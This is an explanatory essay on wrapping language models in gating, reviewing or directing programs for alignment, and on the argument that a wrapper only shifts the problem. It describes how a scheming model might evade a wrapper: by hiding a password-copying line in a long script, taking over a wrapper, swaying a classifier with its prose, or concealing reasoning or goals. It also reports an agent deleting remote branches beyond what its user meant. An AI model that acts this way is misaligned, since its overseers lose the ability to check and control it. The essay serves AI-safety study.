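# Agent wrappers for AI alignment, and the argument that they only move the problem

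## What an agent wrapper is and what it is supposed to do

An agent wrapper is a program, or a second AI model, that surrounds a language model and controls when that model runs, what input it gets and what happens to its answers. Most wrappers do mundane work such as saving files and keeping a record of the conversation. Some people hope that a wrapper could also keep the whole system safe, even though the language model inside it would not be safe on its own. If this worked, developers could leave the largest and least understood part of the system roughly as training left it, and focus on a smaller part that they have a better chance of getting right.

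### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to continue text. During training, the network predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous number of passages, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that each prediction would have been a little better. The finished model writes by predicting one fragment of text, adding it to the existing text, and repeating.

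Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, points out that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, and has no memory between calls. It can write a request to delete a file in a format that software can read, but another program has to delete it.

That other program makes the model into an agent by running a loop. It combines the standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and any history it has kept into one text, which it sends to the model. The model's reply either answers the user or requests a tool call. In the second case, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request or the program reaches a limit. For long-term memory, the program stores notes outside the model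 and adds the relevant ones to the text in later runs.

An AI agent can do things that a chat window cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment, all with little or no human oversight. People want safety wrappers because agents work with so little oversight.

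Engineers call the material around the model a scaffold or a harness, and they disagree on the difference. Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but it acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also defines the harness broadly, as the surrounding scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps its state. The choice of word matters little. A safety wrapper is one use of a scaffold, and the core model is the language model inside it, which does most of the intellectual work.

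The core model only writes text, so every deletion, payment or email has to pass through software that the model did not write, and a developer can put a safety check there.

The Singapore Consensus defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. Developers usually try to achieve this by training the model itself further. In the most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they rated well. The wrapper proposal aims instead to align the system as a whole, and leaves open whether the core model would be aligned if used alone.

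### Directing, reviewing and gating wrappers

Suppose a company's file store is nearly full and the office manager tells an agent to clean it up. The agent finds 40,000 files that nobody has opened in three years and writes a command to delete them. Most are junk, but a few hundred are signed contracts and tax records that the company must keep and has no other copies of.

An agent can do this without malice, and something close to it has happened. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

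A gating wrapper checks each action the agent proposes just before it runs, and either allows it or blocks it. If the agent issues a delete command on the file store, the wrapper blocks it, and the agent has to find another way or ask the manager.

A reviewing wrapper intervenes earlier and gives more feedback. It reads the agent's plan or output and criticises, corrects or rejects it. For example, it might point out that the list of files to delete includes the legal department's folder, and tell the agent to move those files to cheap storage and delete the rest. The agent then revises its work. In some designs, such as the one in Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, the agent does the review itself.

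With a directing wrapper, the agent in the story more or less disappears. The wrapper holds the manager's request and the only access to the file store, and it uses the core model as a resource. It queries the model about which documents a company normally has to keep, and has it sort a list of file names into categories. The wrapper then decides which files to delete and deletes them. The core model may never receive any indication of what its answers were for.

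Any of the three can be plain code, a model, or a mixture. A gate in plain code might refuse every command that deletes more than a hundred files, or any file in the legal folder. Such a rule takes little compute, is predictable, and can't be talked out of a refusal by the core model. But it can't judge whether a particular deletion is harmful, so it blocks the removal of 5,000 temporary files and allows the deletion of a vital contract that somebody saved outside the legal folder by mistake. A directing wrapper in plain code would be a fixed sequence of steps, with the core model filling in one or two of them. That is fine for a job that someone can specify in advance, but not much use for "clean up the file store".

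A gate that is a model can read the manager's request and the command, and judge whether the request authorises the command. This is a large gain, but the developer is now relying on the judgement of a trained model, which the wrapper was supposed to make unnecessary.

Auto mode, the feature from Anthropic's account of the branch incident, is an example of this mixture. Claude Code is a programming agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. By default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, but users approved 93% of the requests and often stopped paying much attention. In auto mode, a gating wrapper decides what to approve instead. Plain code first lets through a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also lets through edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them. Most other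 actions, including shell commands and anything outside the project folder, go to a classifier running on another Claude model. The classifier judges whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal.

The feature's rules cover the file store almost exactly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives mass deletion of files as an example of what the classifier checks for. The programmer Simon Willison printed out part of the default rules. They allow an agent to delete local files in its working directory, but not to irreversibly destroy files that were there before, and they count wandering into other folders as exceeding its scope. Under such rules the agent could delete its own temporary files but not the contracts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max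 and Team plans run in this mode from 14 August 2026.

It is less clear how much a gate of this type has to do with alignment in the full sense. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve
- it makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect
- somebody has planted instructions in a file or web page that it reads
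- it is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own

Blocking the action is the right response to all four, but Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. When it published its account, it said it was not seeing the misaligned case in practice. A wrapper meant to align AI has to handle that case as well.

### Where the proposal comes from

In March 2023, a user named cousin_it published two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The posts set out, briefly and with unusual candor, the idea of using a wrapper to achieve alignment while deliberately leaving the core model unaligned.

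In the first, *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?*, cousin_it thought that choosing the right training text would not be enough to align a language model. The model extrapolates from that text, and its extrapolations would have to lead to good outcomes even when a bad actor is typing the prompts. If the dataset contains instructions for building a nuclear weapon, a bad actor can ask for them. Leaving them out is not obviously right, since a good person might need them in some circumstance, such as to stop an incoming asteroid. And if there is any circumstance in which the model should provide them, a bad actor can imitate that circumstance in the prompt and let the model continue from there.

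On this account, the problem is that extrapolation has no situational awareness. Nothing in a dataset can determine which parts of it the model may repeat, when, or to whom. cousin_it added that a "thin wrapper" such as ChatGPT did not help much because people bypassed it easily.

A commenter objected that "even in the hands of bad actors" was too hard a place to start, because society has other ways of dealing with bad actors, while nobody knew how to guarantee good outcomes from a sufficiently capable model even when its users were good. That seems right about alignment, but the argument still has some force when users are honest. A model that receives only text cannot check whether the text is true, so an honest user who describes the situation wrongly will mislead it just as well as a bad actor would.

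To help, a wrapper therefore needs information that the core model lacks, or at least information that the person typing does not control. In the file store example, this might be the manager's account permissions or the company's schedule of which files it must keep. A wrapper that receives only the same prompt as the core model can add only better judgement.

The second post, *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, concludes that a language model needs a good operator and suggests that the operator could be another AI, smaller than the language model and trained for alignment. The operator would handle all contact with the world and decide when and how to call the language model, which would do most of the cognitive work. This is a directing wrapper, and it is far more ambitious than the gate in Claude Code.

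### Five questions and the author's answers

cousin_it then put five questions to the proposal. The answers are worth taking one at a time, because the post is frank about how few of them rest on anything firm.

According to the post, the core model would "hopefully not" need training for alignment. Developers would train the core only to extrapolate and train the wrapper for alignment. A later paper, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), gives some support for caring more about the system than about the bare model. It argues that most current alignment methods concentrate on bare language models and are unlikely to carry over to the agents that developers build from them. It cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. The paper also says that nobody yet knows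 how large this gap generally is. Even a large gap would show only that aligning the core is not enough, not that developers can safely skip it.

The post's answer to how anyone would train the wrapper is "I don't know". It offers what it calls a handwave, which is that the wrapper is smaller and interacts with the core model in text, so training it for alignment should be simpler than training one big opaque AI for intelligence and alignment at once. The proposal depends on this step, which is also its vaguest. A small model is cheaper to train and perhaps easier to inspect, but it doesn't follow that good judgement is easier to instil in it.

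The third question is whether the wrapper would need to know everything about human values if the core model isn't aligned. cousin_it again answered "hopefully not". The core model has absorbed a great deal of writing about ethics, and cousin_it expected the wrapper to learn to draw on this by using words such as "good", "Bertrand Russell" and "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought things through). This sounds plausible for the file store. The wrapper doesn't need to know the law on tax records, but it does need to know that there is something to ask about, and it needs some way of telling a good answer from a bad one.

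Another hope is that the wrapper would not become a powerful AI of its own, based on the hypothesis that access to the language model would leave the wrapper's own intelligence "stunted". The reasoning seems to be that training rewards results, so if the wrapper can get them by querying the language model, training puts little pressure on the wrapper to develop the same abilities. This is a testable claim about how training affects a model.

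The last question is whether a mesa-optimizer in the core model could take over the wrapper, and it is the only one that cousin_it answers with a plain yes. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that pursues an objective of its own, which may not be the one its developers intended. cousin_it did not know how real the danger was, and thought that researchers would probably need to see mesa-optimizers in the laboratory before they could train the wrapper to avoid invoking them.

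A takeover would happen through the text that the core model sends back. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem in auto mode and removed the agent's own prose from the classifier's input, so that the agent cannot use it to influence the classifier toward a bad decision. A gate can work without that prose because it only has to judge the action, but a directing wrapper has to read the core model's prose, since that is what it called the model to produce.

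Three of the five answers are hopes, one is an admission of ignorance and one is a concession that the danger exists. cousin_it acknowledged that the whole idea might be "fatally incomplete or unworkable" and invited readers to look for flaws in it.

A commenter on *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* replied that a wrapper could not steer the core model towards safety without understanding what the model is doing. A wrapper that could understand this would need superhuman intelligence, so someone would then have to align the wrapper.

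## The argument that the wrapper only moves the problem

The objection starts from a limit on what people can supervise. The commenter on *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* thought that the core concern in alignment is actions whose effects are too complex and subtle for people to judge adequately. An office manager can check whether an agent has listed the right files to delete. If the same agent redesigned how the whole company stores and shares information, the manager might not know even a year later whether the change was good.

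The commenter described two ways this could happen. In one, a brilliant scheming model sneaks harmful actions past its overseers. For example, the cleanup agent might write a script of several thousand lines to move old contracts to cheap storage, with one line that copies a password somewhere the agent can read it later. A reviewer who misses that line will approve the whole script.

The other way involves no bad intent. A model may be caught up in larger "Moloch-driven" systems that people don't understand well enough. Moloch is a nickname, common on LessWrong, for competition that pushes everyone toward an outcome none of them wants. Suppose every landlord in a city uses an AI agent to set rents, and each agent reacts to what the others charge. Rents could climb far beyond what tenants can pay, even if every agent follows its instructions honestly and has no hidden motive. A wrapper that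 checks one increase at a time may approve each one as reasonable.

To catch the password line, a wrapper has to understand the core model's output, but to catch the rent spiral it has to understand the housing market and the other landlords' agents. A wrapper could therefore be excellent at catching the password line and still be useless against the rent spiral. cousin_it's question about a takeover concerned only a core model with its own aims.

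### The dilemma in steps

With its unstated parts filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will take actions whose effects people cannot adequately judge.
2. A wrapper can steer such a system toward safety only if the wrapper understands what the system is doing.
3. A wrapper needs superhuman intelligence to understand this.
4. A wrapper with superhuman intelligence has emergent abilities of its own, meaning abilities that nobody trained or designed into it separately, and these make it a new danger.

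The conclusion is that either the wrapper cannot steer the system (the weak-wrapper branch) or somebody has to align the wrapper (the strong-wrapper branch), so adding a wrapper only shifts the burden of alignment onto it.

The commenter made nearly all of this argument in one sentence and introduced it with "I expect". It is a forecast about very capable systems and is compatible with wrappers working well on weaker ones.

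The third premise is not obviously true, because people may fail to judge an action for lack of time or information rather than intelligence. A programmer could find the password line if she had a month to read the script, and a program of ordinary intelligence could find it in a minute. In cases like this, the wrapper only has to be fast. The premise holds for actions that a capable person couldn't judge even with all the relevant facts and unlimited time. Nobody knows what share of dangerous actions would be like that.

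The first premise, however, creates a further problem that the argument doesn't use, because it also affects how developers train the wrapper. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, an essay on agents built around language models, describes the general problem of reward misspecification. Developers want to reward an AI for actions that produce the outcomes they want, but the reward they define may miss some of those wants. If people can't judge the effects of an action, they will sometimes reward the wrapper for approving a harmful one. The wrapper would then learn to approve whatever looks fine to people, which is the mistake it was supposed to correct.

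### Delay, and whether one step is enough

The commenter still saw some value in the idea, because a wrapper might let people operate at slightly higher capability levels without a catastrophe and so put the problem off for a while. The comment ends by calling that delay "valuable".

The discussion under *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* then turned to what people could do with the delay. The first reply granted that an AI's choices might become too complex for humans to understand, but suggested that people may need only one incremental step. If the wrapper stayed manageable while they made something smarter and faster than the best human researchers without losing alignment, that AI could handle the next steps itself, provided it cared about alignment as much as people do.

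Another commenter found that condition alarming and put most of their probability of disaster there. The first AIs with general human-level ability might be loosely aligned and care about alignment as little as people do. People worry about the risk but still build more capable systems because they are competing. AIs under the same pressure would do the same, but faster and more recklessly, and well before anyone had serious safety norms in place.

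The reply was that these AIs would be fewer and smarter than human researchers, so they would find it easier to coordinate and to solve the problem. The other commenter disputed both points, arguing that humans are only as smart as they had to be to build a technological civilisation, and that an AI could build a dangerous successor without being any smarter than that. Such an AI would already be faster and more knowledgeable than humans. There wouldn't necessarily be few of them either, since it might be easy to run many instances with different characters, and the people instructing them would then have to coordinate too.

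The optimist also expected few agents because AI was much better at extrapolating text than at acting in the world. The first capable agents might therefore be rare, and have both the incentive and the ability to stop rivals from appearing. This described AI fairly well in 2023, but it is a weaker reason now that programmers let agents work with only a gate to approve their commands.

In a third line of objection, a commenter accepted the small steps but questioned their purpose. Each AI would have to build a slightly smarter successor that stayed aligned with both its maker and people. This would have to keep working until some system was powerful enough to prevent an unaligned, self-improving AI from arising anywhere. The commenter thought this required a very high level of capability, and wasn't sure that small steps toward it were much better than big ones. The reply was that small steps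 do help, because the next AI might be about as aligned as people are, or a bit less, but noticeably better at figuring out what alignment is and how to ensure it in the next step.

That answer is only partly convincing, because an AI that speeds up alignment research will normally speed up capability research too. If both go ten times faster, alignment researchers get ten times as much done per month but have a tenth as many months. The handover helps if the new AI is better at alignment research than at capability research, or if it gives alignment more weight than its makers did. People must also be able to tell whether the AI's alignment ideas are good, and the first premise of the dilemma suggests that at some point they can't.

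### A simple model of the dilemma

How long a wrapper delays the problem depends on how quickly the demands on it grow as the core model improves. The following quantitative model is this report's own, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Let *c* be the capability of the core model on some scale. Let *R(c)* be the capability a wrapper needs to keep that core safe, and let *T* be the highest capability at which people can trust a wrapper that has no overseer of its own. A trustworthy wrapper that is strong enough exists as long as *R(c)* is no greater than *T*. The dilemma holds wherever *R(c)* is greater than *T*, because any wrapper people can trust without an overseer is then too weak, and any wrapper strong enough needs an overseer.

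In this example, *T* is 100. If *R(c)* = *c* − 20, the most capable core that a wrapper can cover has *c* = 120, because 120 − 20 = 100. The table gives this limit for three rules and shows how long the core would take to get from 100 to the limit at two rates of progress.

| Capability the wrapper needs | Highest core covered | Delay if capability rises by 10 a year | Delay if capability doubles every year |
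|---|---|---|---|
| *R(c)* = *c* | 100 | none | none |
| *R(c)* = *c* − 20 | 120 | 2 years | about 3 months |
| *R(c)* = *c*/2 | 200 | 10 years | 1 year |

The dilemma applies fully under the first rule, where the wrapper has to be as capable as its core. If people have a method for trusting a wrapper at 100, they can presumably use it on a core at 100 and do without the wrapper. Under the other two rules the wrapper helps, but the core eventually becomes too capable for it, which fits the commenter's view that a wrapper delays the problem. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends as much on the speed of progress as on the wrapper. A wrapper would be a permanent solution only if *R(c)* leveled off below *T*, so that the same wrapper would work however capable the core became.

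A wrapper can also make matters worse. One person responded to *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* that the design "sounds way too capable to be safe", since a directing wrapper turns a model that only continues text into something that acts. Suppose this makes the whole system as hard to oversee as a core 20 points more capable. This cancels the wrapper's advantage under the rule *c* − 20, and the most capable core it can cover drops from 120 back to 100.

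The value of *T* is as uncertain as the shape of *R(c)*, and it first needs a standard of trust. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* offers one possible standard, which counts a system as fully aligned when the risk of it seeking power is low enough to accept. A wrapper could meet that standard and still be a poor judge of scripts and rents, so *T* must also include competence.

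People also disagree about whether weak systems are easier to align than strong ones. Some expect an AI that is just capable enough to take over the research to be much easier to align than a wildly superhuman one. Others reply that machine learning offers no way to engineer a specific goal into any AI, weak or powerful. If they are right, people can trust a weak wrapper only because it is too weak to do much damage, which isn't very reassuring when its decisions control what a far more capable core does.

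### Five ways the argument could fail

The argument could fail at any of the last three premises or at the step to its conclusion. Different evidence is relevant to each of the five possible failures below.

The wrapper might get its understanding from the core model, rather than having to contain it as the third premise assumes. It might ask the core about human values, as cousin_it hoped, and it might also ask what a script does or what would happen if every landlord raised the rent. *R(c)* might then stay low while *c* rises. This works only if the core's explanations are true even when the core has some reason to mislead, or if a modest wrapper can tell true explanations from plausible false ones.

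*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that the language model inside an agent has no incentive to answer misleadingly, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive the agent's actions. But a capable model might well work this out from the questions. A commenter on cousin_it's post raised another doubt, arguing that the characters a language model plays cannot draw on the model's full power to predict text. The wrapper gets its answers from such a character, so even honest answers may fall short of what the model could in some sense have provided.

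Checking work might be easier than producing it. For example, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. If safety were like this, *R(c)* would lie well below *c*, and a modest wrapper could reliably check the work of a far more capable core. But checking those factors takes one multiplication, while certifying a script as safe means establishing that no line in it does harm in any circumstance the script will meet. A defender of the wrapper would have to show that judging safety is easier than acting capably, that it stays easier as the core improves, and that this still holds when the core deliberately produces output that is hard to check. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the conditions under which weak judges can manage this.

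A wrapper might also abstain when in doubt. The second premise is that steering requires understanding, but a gate that blocks every action it can't judge only has to recognise that it can't judge it. This is the only way the argument could fail that might hold *R(c)* flat for good, since blocking a brilliant plan takes no more intelligence than blocking a stupid one. But the gate has to detect when it doesn't understand an action, and a scheming core would make a harmful action look ordinary, so the gate would confidently let it through. Blocking the action also has to be safe. It is usually safe to stop an agent from deleting files, but much less safe to stop one halfway through moving a hospital's patient records.

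Abstention also sacrifices more useful work as the core becomes more capable. If the gate can interpret 90 of every 100 actions from today's core but only 20 of every 100 from its successor, most of the successor's extra ability is wasted. The wrapped system can then do little more than a weaker core could do unwrapped, so the developers might as well use the weaker core. Defenders of abstention have to show that enough useful work gets through the gate.

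The fourth possibility concerns the strong-wrapper branch, which infers danger from superhuman intelligence. That inference is weak. A chess engine plays far better than any person, and nobody considers it dangerous. If a wrapper could understand everything the core does without having goals of its own, it could be far above *T* on the capability scale and still need no aligning in the usual sense, although people would still have to make sure that its judgements were correct. But chess is a tiny, closed world. Somebody would have to show that training can produce broad understanding of the real world without also producing goals. The wrapper would also have to remain free of goals once a program calls it thousands of times a day and acts on its answers.

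Lastly, even if all four premises are true, the wrapper could still be worth building, because moving the problem might make it smaller. Showing this would require evidence that aligning the wrapper, and making sure that it and the core behave well together, takes less work than aligning the core directly.

### Why a burden that moves can also shrink

Suppose the manager of the file store stops reading the lists of files to delete and buys a backup system that keeps a copy of everything for a year. The safety of the contracts now depends on the backup, so in one sense the problem has only moved, and somebody has to check that the backup works. But that is much easier than checking 40,000 files, because the manager can restore a few contracts every month and see whether they come back intact.

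The dilemma's conclusion is that somebody has to align the wrapper. None of its premises compares how hard that is with how hard it is to align the core, so the argument doesn't establish that the problem has only moved. That would require the further premise that a wrapper good enough to help is at least as hard to align as the core.

Arguments of this form are common, and the comparison is often their weakest part. In an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Martín Soto considered the suggestion that a language model merely simulates an agent and isn't one itself. Soto thought this was almost exactly as problematic and that the problem had just gone "one step back", since the simulated agent could treat the whole model as part of its environment and deceive it in order to keep running. But Soto also granted that an agent with one more barrier between itself and the world might be less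 likely to end up with goals about the world, though he wouldn't count on it. We can only judge how much an extra barrier helps by examining that particular barrier.

A wrapper can also be useful if it only partly reduces the risk. If alignment means an acceptably low probability of seeking power, then cutting that probability from one in ten to one in a hundred is valuable, even if one in a hundred is still far too high.

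The strong-wrapper branch doesn't have to go on for ever either. A wrapper that is too capable to trust on its own could have a wrapper too. Under the rule *R(c)* = *c* − 20, a trusted wrapper at 100 can oversee a wrapper at 120, which can oversee a core at 140, and every further layer adds 20. Under *R(c)* = *c*/2, two layers are enough to oversee a core at 400. Under *R(c)* = *c*, extra layers add nothing. But such a stack works only if every layer holds. If each layer has an independent 95 percent chance of holding, ten layers all hold only about 60 percent of the time. The successive generations of AI in the commenters' exchange form the same kind of chain over time.

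cousin_it gave two reasons to think a wrapper is easier to align than its core: it is smaller, and it communicates in text. A third is that some wrappers have a narrower task. In the model, each would let people trust wrappers at a higher capability than they can trust cores. If they could trust a bare core only up to 80 and a wrapper up to 100, a wrapper would be useful even if it had to be as capable as its core, because it would raise the limit from 80 to 100.

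A small wrapper takes less compute to train and is perhaps easier to inspect. But smaller models tend to be less capable, so making the wrapper small to ease alignment also moves it toward the weak-wrapper branch. A small wrapper is a clear gain only if it can still be good at the particular kind of judgement it needs.

Because the wrapper and the core communicate in text, people can read, store and search everything that passes between them, and can write thousands of test cases for the wrapper. How useful this is depends on how much of the core's thinking appears in the text. A commenter on *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* suspected that a sufficiently large language model could learn to deliberate inside the network, without writing its reasoning down, and pointed out that GPT-4 could already solve complicated tasks without thinking out loud. The wrapper would then receive such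 a core's plan without the reasons for it. If the wrapper is itself a language model, it has the same problem, and its written reasons for approving an action may not be its real ones. It can also make things up or be fooled by a cleverly worded input, like other language models.

A narrower task probably helps most, and it helps some wrappers much more than others. A gate that answers one question about one action has little room to pursue anything, and developers can test it much as they would test a spam filter. A directing wrapper has a much broader task. One commenter summed up the hope for it as "Align the captain, not the crew", with the captain using the crew's intelligence without giving them much say in what to do. But a captain decides where the ship goes, so this reason hardly applies to the design that cousin_it proposed. A gate that judges one action at a time can also miss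 harm that builds up over many actions. For example, a wrapper that approves rents one increase at a time is easy to test and trust, but it will approve every step of the spiral.

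## Proposals to borrow the wrapper's understanding from the language model

A wrapper can use the language model's judgement instead of having its own. It can be a short script that calls the model a second time to check whether the plan is safe. If the developers switch to a better model, the wrapper's judgement improves too, without anyone having to train a second system. This seems to remove the weak-wrapper branch of the dilemma.

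### Herd's internal independent review

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural network models of the brain, developed a design of this kind in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*. He published it in 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT had begun to prompt a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal.

Herd compares the reviewer to a new person who arrives to judge each plan that a committee produces. For a language model, "new" means a fresh instance, which is the same trained network called with an empty history. It receives the plan and a question, but none of the reasoning that led to the plan. Applied to the file store, with invented figures, the procedure would run like this:

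1. The agent writes a plan to delete every file that nobody has opened in three years.
2. The script calls a fresh instance, gives it the plan and the manager's goals, and asks how likely the plan is to achieve them.
3. It asks other fresh instances how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect could be. One replies that the company might lose contracts it has no copies of.
4. It describes that side effect to three more instances, in different words each time, and asks for the odds. They answer 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the script averages these to 30.
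5. It has an instance revise the plan with the lost contracts in mind. If the harm is too severe and too likely by thresholds the developer has set, it asks the manager what to do.

Averaging removes some of the noise in the estimates, since a model may give different odds when the wording changes, but it does not correct a mistake that every instance makes.

Herd expects developers to adopt such a review because of its low "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe. Developers want to know whether a plan will work, and they can use the same script to check whether it is safe. As evidence that scripted questions get more out of a model, Herd cites Tree of Thoughts, a program that has GPT-4 propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best. It raised GPT-4's success rate from 4 to 74 percent in the game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make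 24. But most plans are harder to check than an answer to that puzzle, which anyone can verify. The same technique also makes plans more effective, including harmful ones, and Herd acknowledges that improvements help the planner as well as the reviewer.

The reviewer's verdict blocks or changes a plan but isn't used to train the model. Herd contrasts this with constitutional AI, in which Anthropic has a model criticise its own answers against written principles and then trains it on the corrected answers. If developers rewarded the planner for passing review, it would learn to write whatever passes, which might include well-disguised harm. Herd sees no direct pressure on the model to deceive if it isn't trained this way, but he does see indirect pressure, because developers will be tempted to weaken a reviewer that costs too much or vetoes too many plans.

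### Stacking several imperfect layers

Herd doesn't consider the review reliable enough to let an agent run unattended. Language models have blind spots, and an agent that faithfully pursues its goals may still interpret them differently from the people who wrote them. He therefore adds other layers:

- The agent's instructions include goals about safety, such as checking with the user before doing anything dangerous, expensive or likely to take it out of the user's control.
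- People read the agent's written reasoning, an idea Herd takes from the researcher Tamera Lanham. Since one useful plan might involve anything from hundreds to millions of prompts, he expects them to need help from other AI systems.
- The prompts tell the model to play a benevolent character, and the script keeps each history short.
- The developers train the model itself to behave ethically.

The last layer sets Herd apart from cousin_it, who hoped that the core would need no alignment training. Herd wants a core that proposes fewer harmful actions, so that the review has fewer to catch. But he warns that a better-behaved core makes the other layers seem unnecessary in daily use, so developers may not bother to build them.

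The case for stacking layers is that a harmful plan gets through only if every layer misses it. If each of *k* layers misses a harmful plan with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, they all miss it with probability *p*ᵏ. Four layers that each miss one harmful plan in five would together miss one in 625. By contrast, a chain of wrappers that oversee one another can fail if any one of them does.

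This result depends on the layers making independent errors. Suppose one harmful plan in 20 exploits a blind spot that all four layers share. The combined miss rate is then a little over 5 percent, about 32 times the rate for independent layers, and ten more layers with the same blind spot would barely lower it. Only experiments can show how often reviewers share their errors. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If each layer wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe plans and any objection stops the plan, four independent layers stop about 19 percent of safe plans. Developers would then feel the temptation that Herd describes.

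Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) makes a similar case for the development process as a whole. It proposes around half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, such as inspecting the network's internals, testing its behaviour and monitoring it after release. None would be robust enough alone. When one detects a problem, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again.

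The essay acknowledges that this could fail, because every round of testing and retraining favours models that the tests can't catch. Developers with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three tests. Anthropic also expects the strategy to become unreliable for systems that are substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety. Most of Herd's layers have a language model read text that another language model wrote, so they are probably less independent than the layers in the essay.

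A commenter on Herd's post also objected to the cost of reviewing plans. The commenter thought a model relying on common sense would make serious errors when judging a plan to reform a government or reorganise an economy, so it should load whole textbooks on psychology and sociology into its input while reviewing. But doing this for every complicated plan would be expensive, and agents without such reviews would outcompete the careful ones. Herd agreed with nearly all of the commenter's criticisms, but still preferred agents built on language models because he thought most of the problems applied to any advanced AI that people were likely to build first.

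### What Herd has changed since 2023

By early 2025, Herd considered his picture of agents and reviews "somewhat out of date". He had imagined a script that called the model for each check, but OpenAI had since used reinforcement learning to train its o1 and o3 models to reason at length before answering. Herd's *System 2 alignment*, named after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, therefore treats training as the default way to get careful review, although it still allows for scripts.

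Herd's example is OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to recall a written specification of what it should refuse and to reason about it before answering. He finds the tests fairly convincing for that purpose, but doesn't count the result as real alignment, because the method shapes the behaviour of a system that has no strong goals.

Herd thinks scripted and trained reviews serve roughly the same purpose, but the difference between them matters a great deal for the dilemma. A script outside the model can require a review even when the model would skip it. A model trained to review its own plans has no wrapper, so developers who take that route are aligning the core.

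Herd still recommends a fresh instance or a different model for the review, since an agent asked whether it really wants to do something will usually answer yes. He would also let the reviewer reject changes inside the agent, such as a new subgoal of hiding the plan from people or a change in what the agent takes "person" to mean. He has no good way to enforce the verdict on a model trained to reason at length, because inserting an order to do something else may not divert it. A script that controls the tools can still block the action, but the agent may then look for another way to do it.

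In the 2025 post, Herd also asks whether review requires the agent's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that the text reflects how the model reached its decision. Herd thinks a fresh copy might do reasonably well without this, because it may understand jargon that the model invented. But further training could move most of the useful thinking into the network, leaving text almost unrelated to it. Herd says it would then be very hard to tell whether review really worked, even if it seemed to. Herd leaves open whether any of these techniques would align a truly dangerous system.

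In February 2026, Herd was more specific. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* says he now leans toward thinking that such techniques can work up to around the human level and "will probably fail soon after". The summary of his views on his LessWrong page likewise says that things get "really dicey" past that level. He hopes people can use the systems that are still aligned to work out what a solution would look like. His view is close to that of the commenter who first raised the dilemma and thought that a wrapper could give people valuable time.

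### Plans that people can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the ordinary design of a language agent already makes it easier to oversee. They describe Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built, where each agent has a file of plain sentences recording its background, observations and plans. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general lessons from them and writes a plan for the next day. When an agent named Sam Moore decides to run for local office, anyone can open his file and read that he intends to spend the day winning over voters.

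The program determines what these sentences do, because it makes the agent act on the plan in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that people can find out what an agent wants by reading these sentences, and can disable an agent that plans to seek power. They think AI systems less capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, could do this reading automatically. In terms of the dilemma, they claim that a wrapper needs less capability to understand a plan than the core needs to write it.

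To show how much this might matter, they take four probabilities that Carlsmith published in 2021, all conditional on somebody building AGI, and reduce the first three by amounts they consider reasonable.

| Step toward catastrophe | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some AGI meets inputs that make it seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
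| It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 1.9%** | **about 0.05%** |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the reductions, which are judgements rather than measurements. The larger reduction makes the risk 200 times smaller, and the smaller one about five times smaller.

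Their argument assumes that the sentences in the file determine what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the process by which the language model writes a plan remains uninterpretable, and compare it to the neurons behind a human decision. They consider the objection that a future model, "GPT-10", might develop goals of its own. Asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it could write a readable plan that would produce a party and also serve its own ends, without including the reason for some of the details.

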